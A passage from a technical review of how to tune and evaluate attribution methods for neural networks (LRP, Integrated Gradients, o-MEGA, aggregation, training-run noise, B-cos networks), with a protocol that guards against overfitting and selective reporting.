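Two comparisons would help show what the search contributed. The first is between the tuned αβ rule and the same rule with a standard value such as α = 2. Without it, readers can't tell whether the gain comes from tuning or from the choice of rule. The second is between the tuned ε rule and LRP-0. The search allowed ε to come arbitrarily close to 0, so it could have nearly reproduced LRP-0, but the tuned rule's faithfulness was only 0.058, compared with 0.086 for LRP-0. The search may have missed better values of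 ε, or the values it found may not have worked on other images.

The sparseness search produced maps that outline objects, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network may recognise objects by their contours. But the same network gave broad, diffuse maps when they optimised faithfulness or sensitivity, so the outlines may come only from rewarding sparseness. A user who saw only the sparse maps could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the network.

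### o-MEGA

A search can also choose the attribution method itself. *o-MEGA* (Kriš, Kopčan and colleagues, 2025) does this for a model that finds fact-checked claims matching social media posts. The attribution scores belong to words or parts of words instead of pixels. The tool searches over 11 methods, including occlusion, LIME, the plain gradient and a form of LRP, together with their settings.

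They rated each explanation on faithfulness, which measured how the match changed when they removed words, and on plausibility, which measured agreement with the words that human annotators had marked in 512 pairs of posts and claims. The table gives the results for four of the methods.

| Method | Faithfulness | Plausibility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.963 | 0.675 | 0.819 |
| Gradient SHAP (gradients averaged over baselines and noise) | 0.967 | 0.627 | 0.797 |
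| Plain gradient | 0.966 | 0.621 | 0.794 |
| LRP | 0.927 | 0.354 | 0.641 |

The average gives both scores equal weight, but plausibility almost entirely determines the ranking because it varies by 0.32 across the 11 methods, while faithfulness varies by only 0.04. Faithfulness would need more than 92% of the weight for Gradient SHAP to rank above occlusion. The search therefore mostly selects the explanation that people expect. For the tumour classifier that detects a cross on the X-ray, it would favour a map that highlights the tumour over one that highlights the cross.

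The recommended method also varied between runs. Occlusion ranked first in the table above, but in a comparison of search algorithms, all three that optimised the combined score selected the plain gradient, with scores of about 0.78. One of the three tried all 35 candidates and should have found occlusion if the candidates and scoring were the same, so the runs must have differed somehow. Trying all 35 took only 1.1 hours, so a user with so few candidates can rank them all without a search algorithm. Kriš and colleagues mention no held-out pairs for checking the top-ranked candidate.

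### How a search overfits

A search can overfit to the images it uses. Suppose 100 settings are equally good, with a true average score of 0.5, and that scores vary between images with a standard deviation of 0.16. The average over 64 images then has a standard error of 0.02. If the errors are independent, the best of the 100 settings will score about 0.55 by luck, and the best of 2,592 about 0.57. On new images, the winning setting's score will drop back to about 0.5. In practice the bias is smaller because all the settings are scored on the same images, so their errors are partly shared.

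A search can also overfit to the metric, and testing on new images doesn't reveal this. If a metric rewards smooth maps, for example, the search will find settings that produce smooth maps, and these will score well on new images too. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) describes a form of manipulation, which can be unintentional, in which explanations are optimised for a metric but don't reflect the model's decision process. Detecting this problem requires a second metric that the search didn't optimise.

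*Playing the network backward* shows how large the effect can be. It extends the αβ rule with several new settings, including one that concentrates relevance on the strongest inputs. The researchers tried 2,021 configurations across all the methods they compared, using 50 validation images. For each method, they chose one configuration for localization and another for faithfulness, then tested both once on 565 other images. The table shows the results on ViT-B/16.

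| Configuration | Share of attribution on the object (higher is better) | Pixel flipping (lower is better) | Greatest change under small image changes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended αβ rule, standard values | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| Extended αβ rule, tuned for localization | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 |
| AttnLRP, tuned for localization | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 |

Tuning for localization put much more of the attribution on the object, and the gain held on new images. But the maps became less faithful and over four times as sensitive to small changes in the image. Reporting only localization would have made this look like a clear improvement. Choosing the configuration for faithfulness improved the pixel-flipping score to 6.78, which was still worse than the score for AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers.

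The researchers also applied the tuned configuration unchanged to another dataset, Pascal VOC, but retuned the competing methods for it. The configuration still had the highest share of attribution on the object, at 0.459 against 0.413 for the best competitor. It therefore hadn't just adapted to the 50 tuning images, although its weakness in faithfulness remained.

Tuning only one of the methods in a comparison gives it an unfair advantage. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) uses the same faithfulness test to select LRP's propagation rules and to rank LRP above other explanation methods. Part of LRP's lead could come from this selection, though it may well be the best method for those models.

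### Selective reporting

Trying many settings and showing only the best-looking map misleads readers, even when the search is done by hand. Suppose a region has nothing to do with a prediction, but each of 20 settings has an independent 10% chance of highlighting it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and a reader who sees only that map can't know what the others showed.

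The closest research is about choosing models rather than attribution settings. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) studied how easily an analyst could find an accurate model with a desired explanation. They named the practice after p-hacking, the selective reporting of statistically significant results. Using 23 tabular datasets, they started from a standard model, found its most important feature, and looked for more accurate models in which that feature was not in the top three.

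An hour of automatic model building found no such model for about a third of the datasets. For a similar share, almost every more accurate model qualified. When the search optimized for both accuracy and the desired explanation, it found a suitable model within an hour for 15 datasets, and in under six minutes for 14 of them. In simulations, the manipulation worked when other features carried the same information as the one the analyst wanted to hide. If all features are independent, an analyst can't shift the importance without losing accuracy.

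Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has done this in practice. But searching over attribution settings would probably be easier, because the analyst doesn't have to train any models and the network's accuracy stays the same whichever setting produces the map. In the IG example with a dark object on a bright background, switching from a black to a white baseline moved all of the attribution from the background to the object, and both baselines are defensible.

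The choice of metric settings can also be used to manipulate results. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024), Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström found that seemingly harmless changes to the evaluation settings greatly altered the results for several explanation methods and models. They propose ranking methods across many evaluation settings instead of just one.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that a reviewer build many plausible models and plot a histogram of their explanations. If the published explanation lies at the edge, the analyst may have selected it. The same check would work for attribution settings. For example, if a published map has 70% of its positive scores on a lesion, but maps from 20 other reasonable settings have only 20–45% there, the published map is not representative. Sharma and colleagues also recommend registering the analysis plan in advance, provided it covers the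 full range of options.

### A tuning protocol

1. **Fix the purpose and the metric.** Write down what the map is for and which score suits that purpose before looking at any maps. If two scores matter, decide how to weigh them, and check on a few images that neither varies so much more than the other that it decides the ranking alone.
2. **Fix the metric's settings.** Choose the fill values, patch sizes and scaling of the maps in advance, preferably with several fills. Check that the scores stay within their possible range, since a correlation above 1 would have exposed the problem in EVO-LRP immediately.
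3. **Check the implementation.** Folding must leave the predictions unchanged, and the relevance must add up as the rule requires. *HiLRP* describes a case in which a normalization layer escaped its special rule. The relevance of every token (image patch) then summed to zero, but the software reported no error.
4. **List the candidates.** Include the published default, and group the layers if there are too many combinations. Give competing methods a comparable number of tries.
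5. **Separate the images.** Use one set for tuning and another for testing, with no image in both. If several images show the same patient or object, keep them in the same set.
6. **Search, then look around the winner.** If neighbouring values score almost as well, the result is less likely to be luck. Where several settings are practically tied, take the one closest to the default.
7. **Test once.** Score the winner and the default on the test images, using the metric from step 1 and at least one that the search didn't optimise. The second metric should have different weaknesses. For example, insertion is a poor check on deletion because both depend on the fill value, whereas a planted pattern with a known effect is more informative.
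8. **Compare image by image.** Report the average difference from the default and the share of images on which the tuned setting wins. Keep the default if the gain disappears on the test images or if the second metric gets clearly worse.
9. **Report every setting tried.** Give the number of candidates, their ranges and the spread of their scores, and show the default map next to the tuned one.

If the tuned setting fails the test, testing the runner-up requires new images, because reusing the same test images would make them part of the search.

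## Reducing the number of choices

Each setting a user tunes requires a metric, separate test images and a record of the values tried, so it helps to tune fewer settings. A user can remove some choices by averaging over a setting instead of picking one value, using a method derived from axioms, or using a network whose structure determines the attribution map, but each of these approaches adds other choices.

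### Averaging over settings

Maps that differ only in numerical settings or random seed estimate the same quantity, so averaging them is safe, but it isn't always efficient. For example, the mean of two Integrated Gradients (IG) maps computed with 20 and 200 steps contains half the error of the 20-step map, and the 200-step map alone would be better.

An average over values of a defining setting has a clear meaning only if the user can say what the distribution of those values represents. Expected Gradients meets this condition because it averages over training images, which compares the input image with a typical one. An average over whichever noise levels or layers the user happened to try has no clear meaning.

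The mean can also hide disagreement between baselines. In the earlier example of a dark object on a bright background, the object scored 0 with a black baseline and 1 with a white one. Its mean is 0.5, the same as for a pixel that scores 0.5 with both baselines. Their standard deviations are 0.5 and 0, so a reader needs a map of the standard deviation next to the mean map to tell them apart.

This spread doesn't measure how uncertain the prediction is, because the network and its output are the same for both baselines. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) interprets the variance of attribution scores as a sign of uncertain predictions, but it uses the variance across an ensemble of networks. That interpretation is valid only for attribution methods that are linear in the prediction and preserve its total.

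Averaging can lose information, which Bensmail (2025) measured in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*. The study varied a training hyperparameter rather than an attribution setting, but the problem is similar. Bensmail fitted 10,000 logistic regression models to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by gene activity, using 100 strengths of regularisation (a penalty on large weights) on each of 100 splits of the data. Strongly and weakly regularised models differed by only 0.21 percentage points in accuracy but ranked different genes highest.

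Bensmail then simulated analysts who average the gene scores over a range of regularisation strengths and report the top 50 genes. The reported list shared 41 genes with the closest single model, but the centre of the analyst's range largely determined which model that was (rank correlation 0.92). The gene HMGCS2 was in the top 50 of strongly regularised models in 73 of 100 splits but appeared in none of the 50 simulated reports. For 43 of the 50 analysts, the list combined genes from both kinds of model more fully than any model they had fitted. Similarly, a mean attribution map can depend on the range of settings and combine regions that no single setting highlights together.

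Bensmail cites a stricter alternative by Laberge and others (2023), who keep only the statements on which all sufficiently accurate models agree. A user could apply the same rule to settings and report that one region outranks another only if it does so at every plausible value. With the black and white baselines, the user couldn't rank the object against the background. That result is less informative than a mean of 0.5 but also less misleading.

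### Combining different methods

Researchers have also averaged maps from different attribution methods. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019), by Rieger and Hansen, proposes two rules. AGG-Mean is the plain average, and AGG-Var divides the average at each pixel by the disagreement between the methods:

$$\text{AGG-Var}_i=\frac{\bar\phi_i}{\sigma_i+\varepsilon}$$

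Here $\bar\phi_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores at pixel i, and ε is a small constant. Rieger and Hansen report that both rules located relevant regions more accurately than any single method and were harder to manipulate.

AGG-Var can favour pixels that all methods score low. Suppose three methods give one pixel 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and all three give another pixel 0.1. With ε = 0.01, AGG-Var gives the first pixel 4.6 and the second 10. The first pixel ranks higher only if ε is above about 0.023, so ε is a defining setting here. The scaling of the maps before averaging is another. Mahlau and Nolde (2022) compare several ways to scale them in *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques*.

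In *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) calculate a separate set of weights for combining the attribution maps of each image. The weights are non-negative, add up to 1, and minimise a chosen squared error, such as infidelity. For such errors, the combined map's error equals the weighted average of the individual maps' errors minus a term that measures how much the maps differ.

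Suppose that altering an image lowers the output by 0.5, and two maps predict drops of 0.3 and 0.8. Their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.09, but the average prediction, 0.55, has a squared error of only 0.0025. If the predictions were 0.6 and 0.9, the average would have a squared error of 0.0625, which is larger than the first map's 0.01. Averaging therefore helps most when the methods err in different directions.

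Decker and colleagues tested this on 500 ImageNet images. They calculated the weights from 50 random alterations per image and scored the maps on 200 new alterations. The table gives the infidelity (lower is better) for ResNet18 and for DeiT, a vision transformer.

| Map | ResNet18 | DeiT |
|---|---|---|
| Best of seven single methods | 2.916 (SmoothGrad) | 0.385 (Grad-CAM) |
| Plain average | 2.928 | 0.449 |
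| Weights for faithfulness and stability | 2.729 | 0.339 |
| Weights for faithfulness only | 2.595 | 0.335 |

On all five networks tested, the plain average was worse than the best single method, sometimes only slightly, while the optimised weights were better. However, the gain depends on the metric. In a separate ROAD test on ResNet18, the weights optimised for faithfulness did worse than guided backpropagation alone, and the weights optimised for stability did best.

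The approach can also help with the settings of a single method. Decker and colleagues combined six versions of LIME that differed in their superpixels and sparsity. The optimisation gave more weight to the sparse versions when the object was small, so no single degree of sparsity suited every image.

The user still has to choose the candidate methods, the metric and its fill value. Anyone optimising for two metrics also has to choose how to weight them. Decker and colleagues add infidelity and sensitivity with equal weight, but infidelity is about eight times as large on ResNet18 as on DeiT, so the balance between the two metrics differs between networks. Candidates should first pass the parameter-randomization test. Guided backpropagation fails this test but was the most stable single method on three of the networks, so optimising for stability could favour it.

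### Variation between training runs

Even if a user could settle every attribution setting, training the same network again could change the map. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained ensembles of 30 networks that differed only in their random initial weights and the random order of the training images. They computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores at each pixel across the ensemble, and from these a signal-to-noise ratio:

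$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert_2}{\lVert\sigma\rVert_2}$$

The table gives the averages for Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. SHAP averages a feature's effect over subsets of the other features.

| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| IG | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| SmoothGrad applied to IG | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
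| LIME | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.25 |

If the training runs are independent, the typical cosine similarity between the maps of two networks is roughly SNR²/(1 + SNR²). For ResNet18, this is 0.26 for the plain gradient and 0.85 for last-layer Grad-CAM. Part of Grad-CAM's lead may come from its final ReLU, which removes negative scores. Even unrelated maps can have a high SNR if they have no negative scores. For example, maps of random values between 0 and 1 would have an SNR of 1.7, because their mean is positive everywhere. The ReLU probably doesn't explain the whole lead, because structural similarity gave a broadly similar ranking on four example images.

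The initial weights accounted for only part of the variation. When Woerl and colleagues used the same initial weights for every network, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of the plain gradient rose only from 0.69 to 0.83. In smaller networks, extra width raised the SNR, while depth and nonlinear layers lowered it.

Their remedy is to average the maps of many independently trained networks. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) grows with the square root of the number of networks, so averaging 30 networks raises it 5.5-fold and averaging 50 raises it sevenfold. For ResNet18, reaching an SNR of 3 takes about 26 networks with the plain gradient but only two with last-layer Grad-CAM. Averaging accounts for random variation in training but not for the choice of architecture or training hyperparameters, which stayed fixed.

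Whether the variation between training runs matters for tuning depends on the purpose of the map. Suppose two noise levels give maps with a similarity of 0.9 on one network, while maps from two training runs have a similarity of 0.26. A scientist who wants to learn about the data gains little from refining the noise level before averaging the maps over several networks. But averaging doesn't suit someone explaining a network already in use, because it would mix in other networks.

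Averaging across networks can't always produce a clear ranking. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a machine-checked proof, argues that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once, where "complete" seems to mean that the ranking orders every pair of features. If two pixels always have the same value, one network may use the first and another the second. A faithful ranking then changes between the networks, while averaging across them can leave the two pixels tied.

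*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) proposes checking the agreement between models for each case. It supports reporting an explanation when its reliability score is above 0.7 and recommends a warning when the score is below 0.5. But agreement between networks doesn't prove that a map is faithful, because a poor method may produce the same misleading map for all of them.

### What axioms can't guarantee

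Axioms can narrow the choice of method. Some sets of axioms allow only IG's straight path but don't determine the baseline. However, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that a method can satisfy attractive axioms and still fail to predict how the network responds to a change in the input.

Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as IG and SHAP. Here, linear means that if the network is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, an input's score depends only on its own function. The theorem also requires a baseline outside the range of changes the user is interested in, and a class of networks rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions. Moderately sized ReLU networks are rich enough.

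The functions below all output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 2. By completeness, the attribution to x at x = 2 must be 1 for each function.

| Function | Attribution at x = 2 | Effect of a small increase in x |
|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 1 | Output rises |
| min(x, 1) | 1 | Output stays the same |
| 2x − 3·ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | Output falls |

A user therefore can't tell from the attribution whether raising the input would raise the output. Two functions can also be identical around x = 2 but get different attributions because they differ near the baseline.

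Bilodeau and colleagues state this as a limit on any rule that uses the attribution to decide between two kinds of local behaviour. For any such rule, the guaranteed rates of correct decisions for the two kinds add up to at most 1, which random guessing also achieves. For example, if a rule is guaranteed to detect a network's use of a watermark at least 70% of the time, its guaranteed rate of clearing networks that ignore the watermark is at most 30%.

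These are worst-case guarantees, so trained networks might behave better. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and tested whether the attributions predicted how the network's output changed. IG and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all cases. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on the three image datasets. For IG, a baseline of minimum values generally beat a baseline of zeros, though both were often close to guessing.

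The image results are weak evidence about whole regions, because the test used only ten single pixels per image. SmoothGrad's noise may also have been set too high. The notation suggests a variance of 0.1, or σ = 0.32, which is well above the usual 0.1–0.2 (10–20% of the range) for pixels between 0 and 1.

The theorem limits what tuning can achieve without a defined task. It holds for every baseline outside the relevant range, so trying more such baselines can't restore the guarantee. A baseline inside the range can help. For example, a baseline of 1.9 gives the third function in the table an attribution of −0.1, which has the right sign but describes only a change of 0.1. A better score on a general metric also doesn't guarantee success at a particular task. Subhash and colleagues likewise separate an explanation's measurable properties from the final test of whether it helps people do their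 task.

Several uses of attribution remain sound. The plain gradient correctly predicts the effect of sufficiently small changes, and most attribution methods recover a linear model correctly. An IG map still validly describes how the output changes between the baseline and the image, but it is not a prediction about other changes.

Even the gradient needs a further assumption to predict the effect of a change that isn't tiny. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could be. Among all differentiable functions, the gradient at one point isn't informative, because the function can bend sharply just beyond that point. It becomes informative if the function is known to have low gradients and curvature. For example, if the second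 derivative never exceeds 1 in size, the gradient predicts the effect of a change of 0.1 to within 0.005. The developer can also vouch that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood. Günther and colleagues worked with tabular data and leave images to future research.

### Testing the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the task precisely and then query the network itself. To find out whether a feature matters, they sample n values of the feature within a distance δ and check whether the output ever changes by more than ε. If the output can't change faster than L times the input, the chance of detecting a feature that matters is at least

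$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n.$$

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries detect such a feature with 92% probability. The test never flags a feature that the network ignores, because changing that feature doesn't change the output.

The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features can act together. For ten pixels and the same values, Bilodeau and colleagues need about 20,000 queries to reach a detection rate of over 90%. This fits a success rate of about one query in 9,500 (0.4⁻¹⁰). An unrestricted test of a watermark with hundreds of pixels is therefore infeasible. L is also rarely known for a real network.

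Users can often test a specific suspicion without an attribution map. For example, a user who suspects that a model relies on a watermark can remove it from some images, add it to others and record how the scores change. The user doesn't have to choose a layer, noise level or baseline, only how to fill in the removed area. An attribution map can still help the user decide which region to test.

### Networks that determine their own explanations

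Another approach is to change the network so that its computation provides the explanation. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, replace the linear step in each unit with

$$\text{B-cos}(x;w)=\hat w^{\top}x\cdot|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1},$$

where $\hat w$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1 and B is a constant, usually 2. The cosine measures how well the input aligns with the weights. For the input (3, 4) and the weights (1, 0), the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 3 with B = 1 and 1.8 with B = 2. If the weights were (0.6, 0.8), which point in the same direction as the input, the output would be 5 for every B.

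Once the cosine factor is known for a given image, each unit is a weighted sum of its inputs. The layers can then be multiplied together into a single matrix:

$$f(x)=W(x)\,x$$

To explain class c, the method multiplies each input by its entry in row c of W(x). The network has no bias terms, so these products add up to the logit for class c. The user doesn't have to choose a baseline, a path or a noise level.

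*B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the approach to graph networks, points out that a ReLU network can be rewritten in a similar way. Unlike ReLU training, B-cos training pushes the weights towards patterns in the input. A unit can reach a high output only if its weights align with its input, so the rows of W(x) come to resemble parts of the recognised objects.

The decomposition is exact but not unique. In the example with B = 2, it gives the first input 1.8 and the second 0, yet the second input affects the output, which would be 3 if that input were 0 instead of 4. Gradient times input accounts for this effect, giving 2.95 and −1.15, which also add up to 1.8. B-cos explanations treat the cosine factor as fixed, a convention built into the method.

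### The cost of B-cos networks

The table shows the ImageNet accuracy of several B-cos networks and how well different maps locate the right image in a grid. The IG scores are derived from the differences that Böhle and colleagues report. Chance is 11% for the convolutional networks, which were tested on grids of nine images, and 25% for the transformers (ViT), which were tested on grids of four.

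| Network | Accuracy (difference from ordinary version) | IG, ordinary network | IG, B-cos network | B-cos explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% (−0.2) | 26.9% | 57.5% | 90.2% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 75.6% (−2.0) | 27.1% | 63.0% | 91.2% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 77.5% (−5.0) | 23.1% | 31.9% | 69.6% |
| ViT-Tiny | 60.0% (−10.3) | 39.8% | 57.6% | 69.8% |
| ViT-Base | 74.4% (−0.9) | 42.1% | 55.2% | 74.6% |
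| ViT-Base with convolutional first layers | 77.1% (+0.3) | 42.0% | 57.9% | 86.5% |

The loss of accuracy ranges from zero to ten points and is largest for small transformers. For ResNet-50, about half of the gain in localization comes from changing the network, since IG also improves. The rest comes from the B-cos explanation. Grad-CAM also localized well, but it explains only the last part of a network.

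B-cos networks move several choices from the explanation to the architecture and training:

- **The exponent B.** On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 93.8% at B = 1.25 to 92.4% at B = 2.5, while localization improved. Accuracy and localization therefore favour different values.
- **The image encoding.** Black pixels are zeros and can't contribute to a weighted sum, which is the same blind spot as in IG with a black baseline. Böhle and colleagues add the inverted colours as three extra channels, so no pixel is zero in every channel.
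- **The training target.** Some networks learned to use the edges of the image to raise the scores of all classes together. The maps showed this correctly but were hard to interpret. Changing the target values for the wrong classes solved the problem, as did explaining the difference from the average logit.
- **Normalization and position.** Normalization layers have to lose their bias terms. Transformers also add information about each patch's position, which the explanation of the image doesn't include.

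A B-cos network also has to be trained or converted, so it can't explain an existing ordinary network. *B-cos LM* (2025) converts pre-trained language models and reports explanations as good as those of B-cos models trained from scratch, with much less training. Robust training also made maps less sensitive to settings, but it reduced accuracy more than any B-cos version in the table did.

### When each approach is worth its cost

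| Situation | Approach | Main cost | Choices that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only seeds or numerical settings differ | Increase the accuracy of one map | More gradients | All defining settings |
| Several defining values are equally defensible | Show the mean with its spread, or only the rankings that all values share | A few more maps | Range and weighting of the values |
| One metric closely matches the purpose | Optimise a combination of methods | Several methods and many queries per image | Candidates, metric, fill value |
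| The aim is to discover patterns in the data | Average over retrained networks | Often 10–50 training runs | Architecture, training hyperparameters, method |
| The question concerns one known feature | Change the feature and query the network | Preparing altered images | Size of the change, replacement content |
| The network hasn't been trained yet and needs detailed explanations | Train a B-cos network | Up to ten points of accuracy in the tests above | B, encoding, training target |
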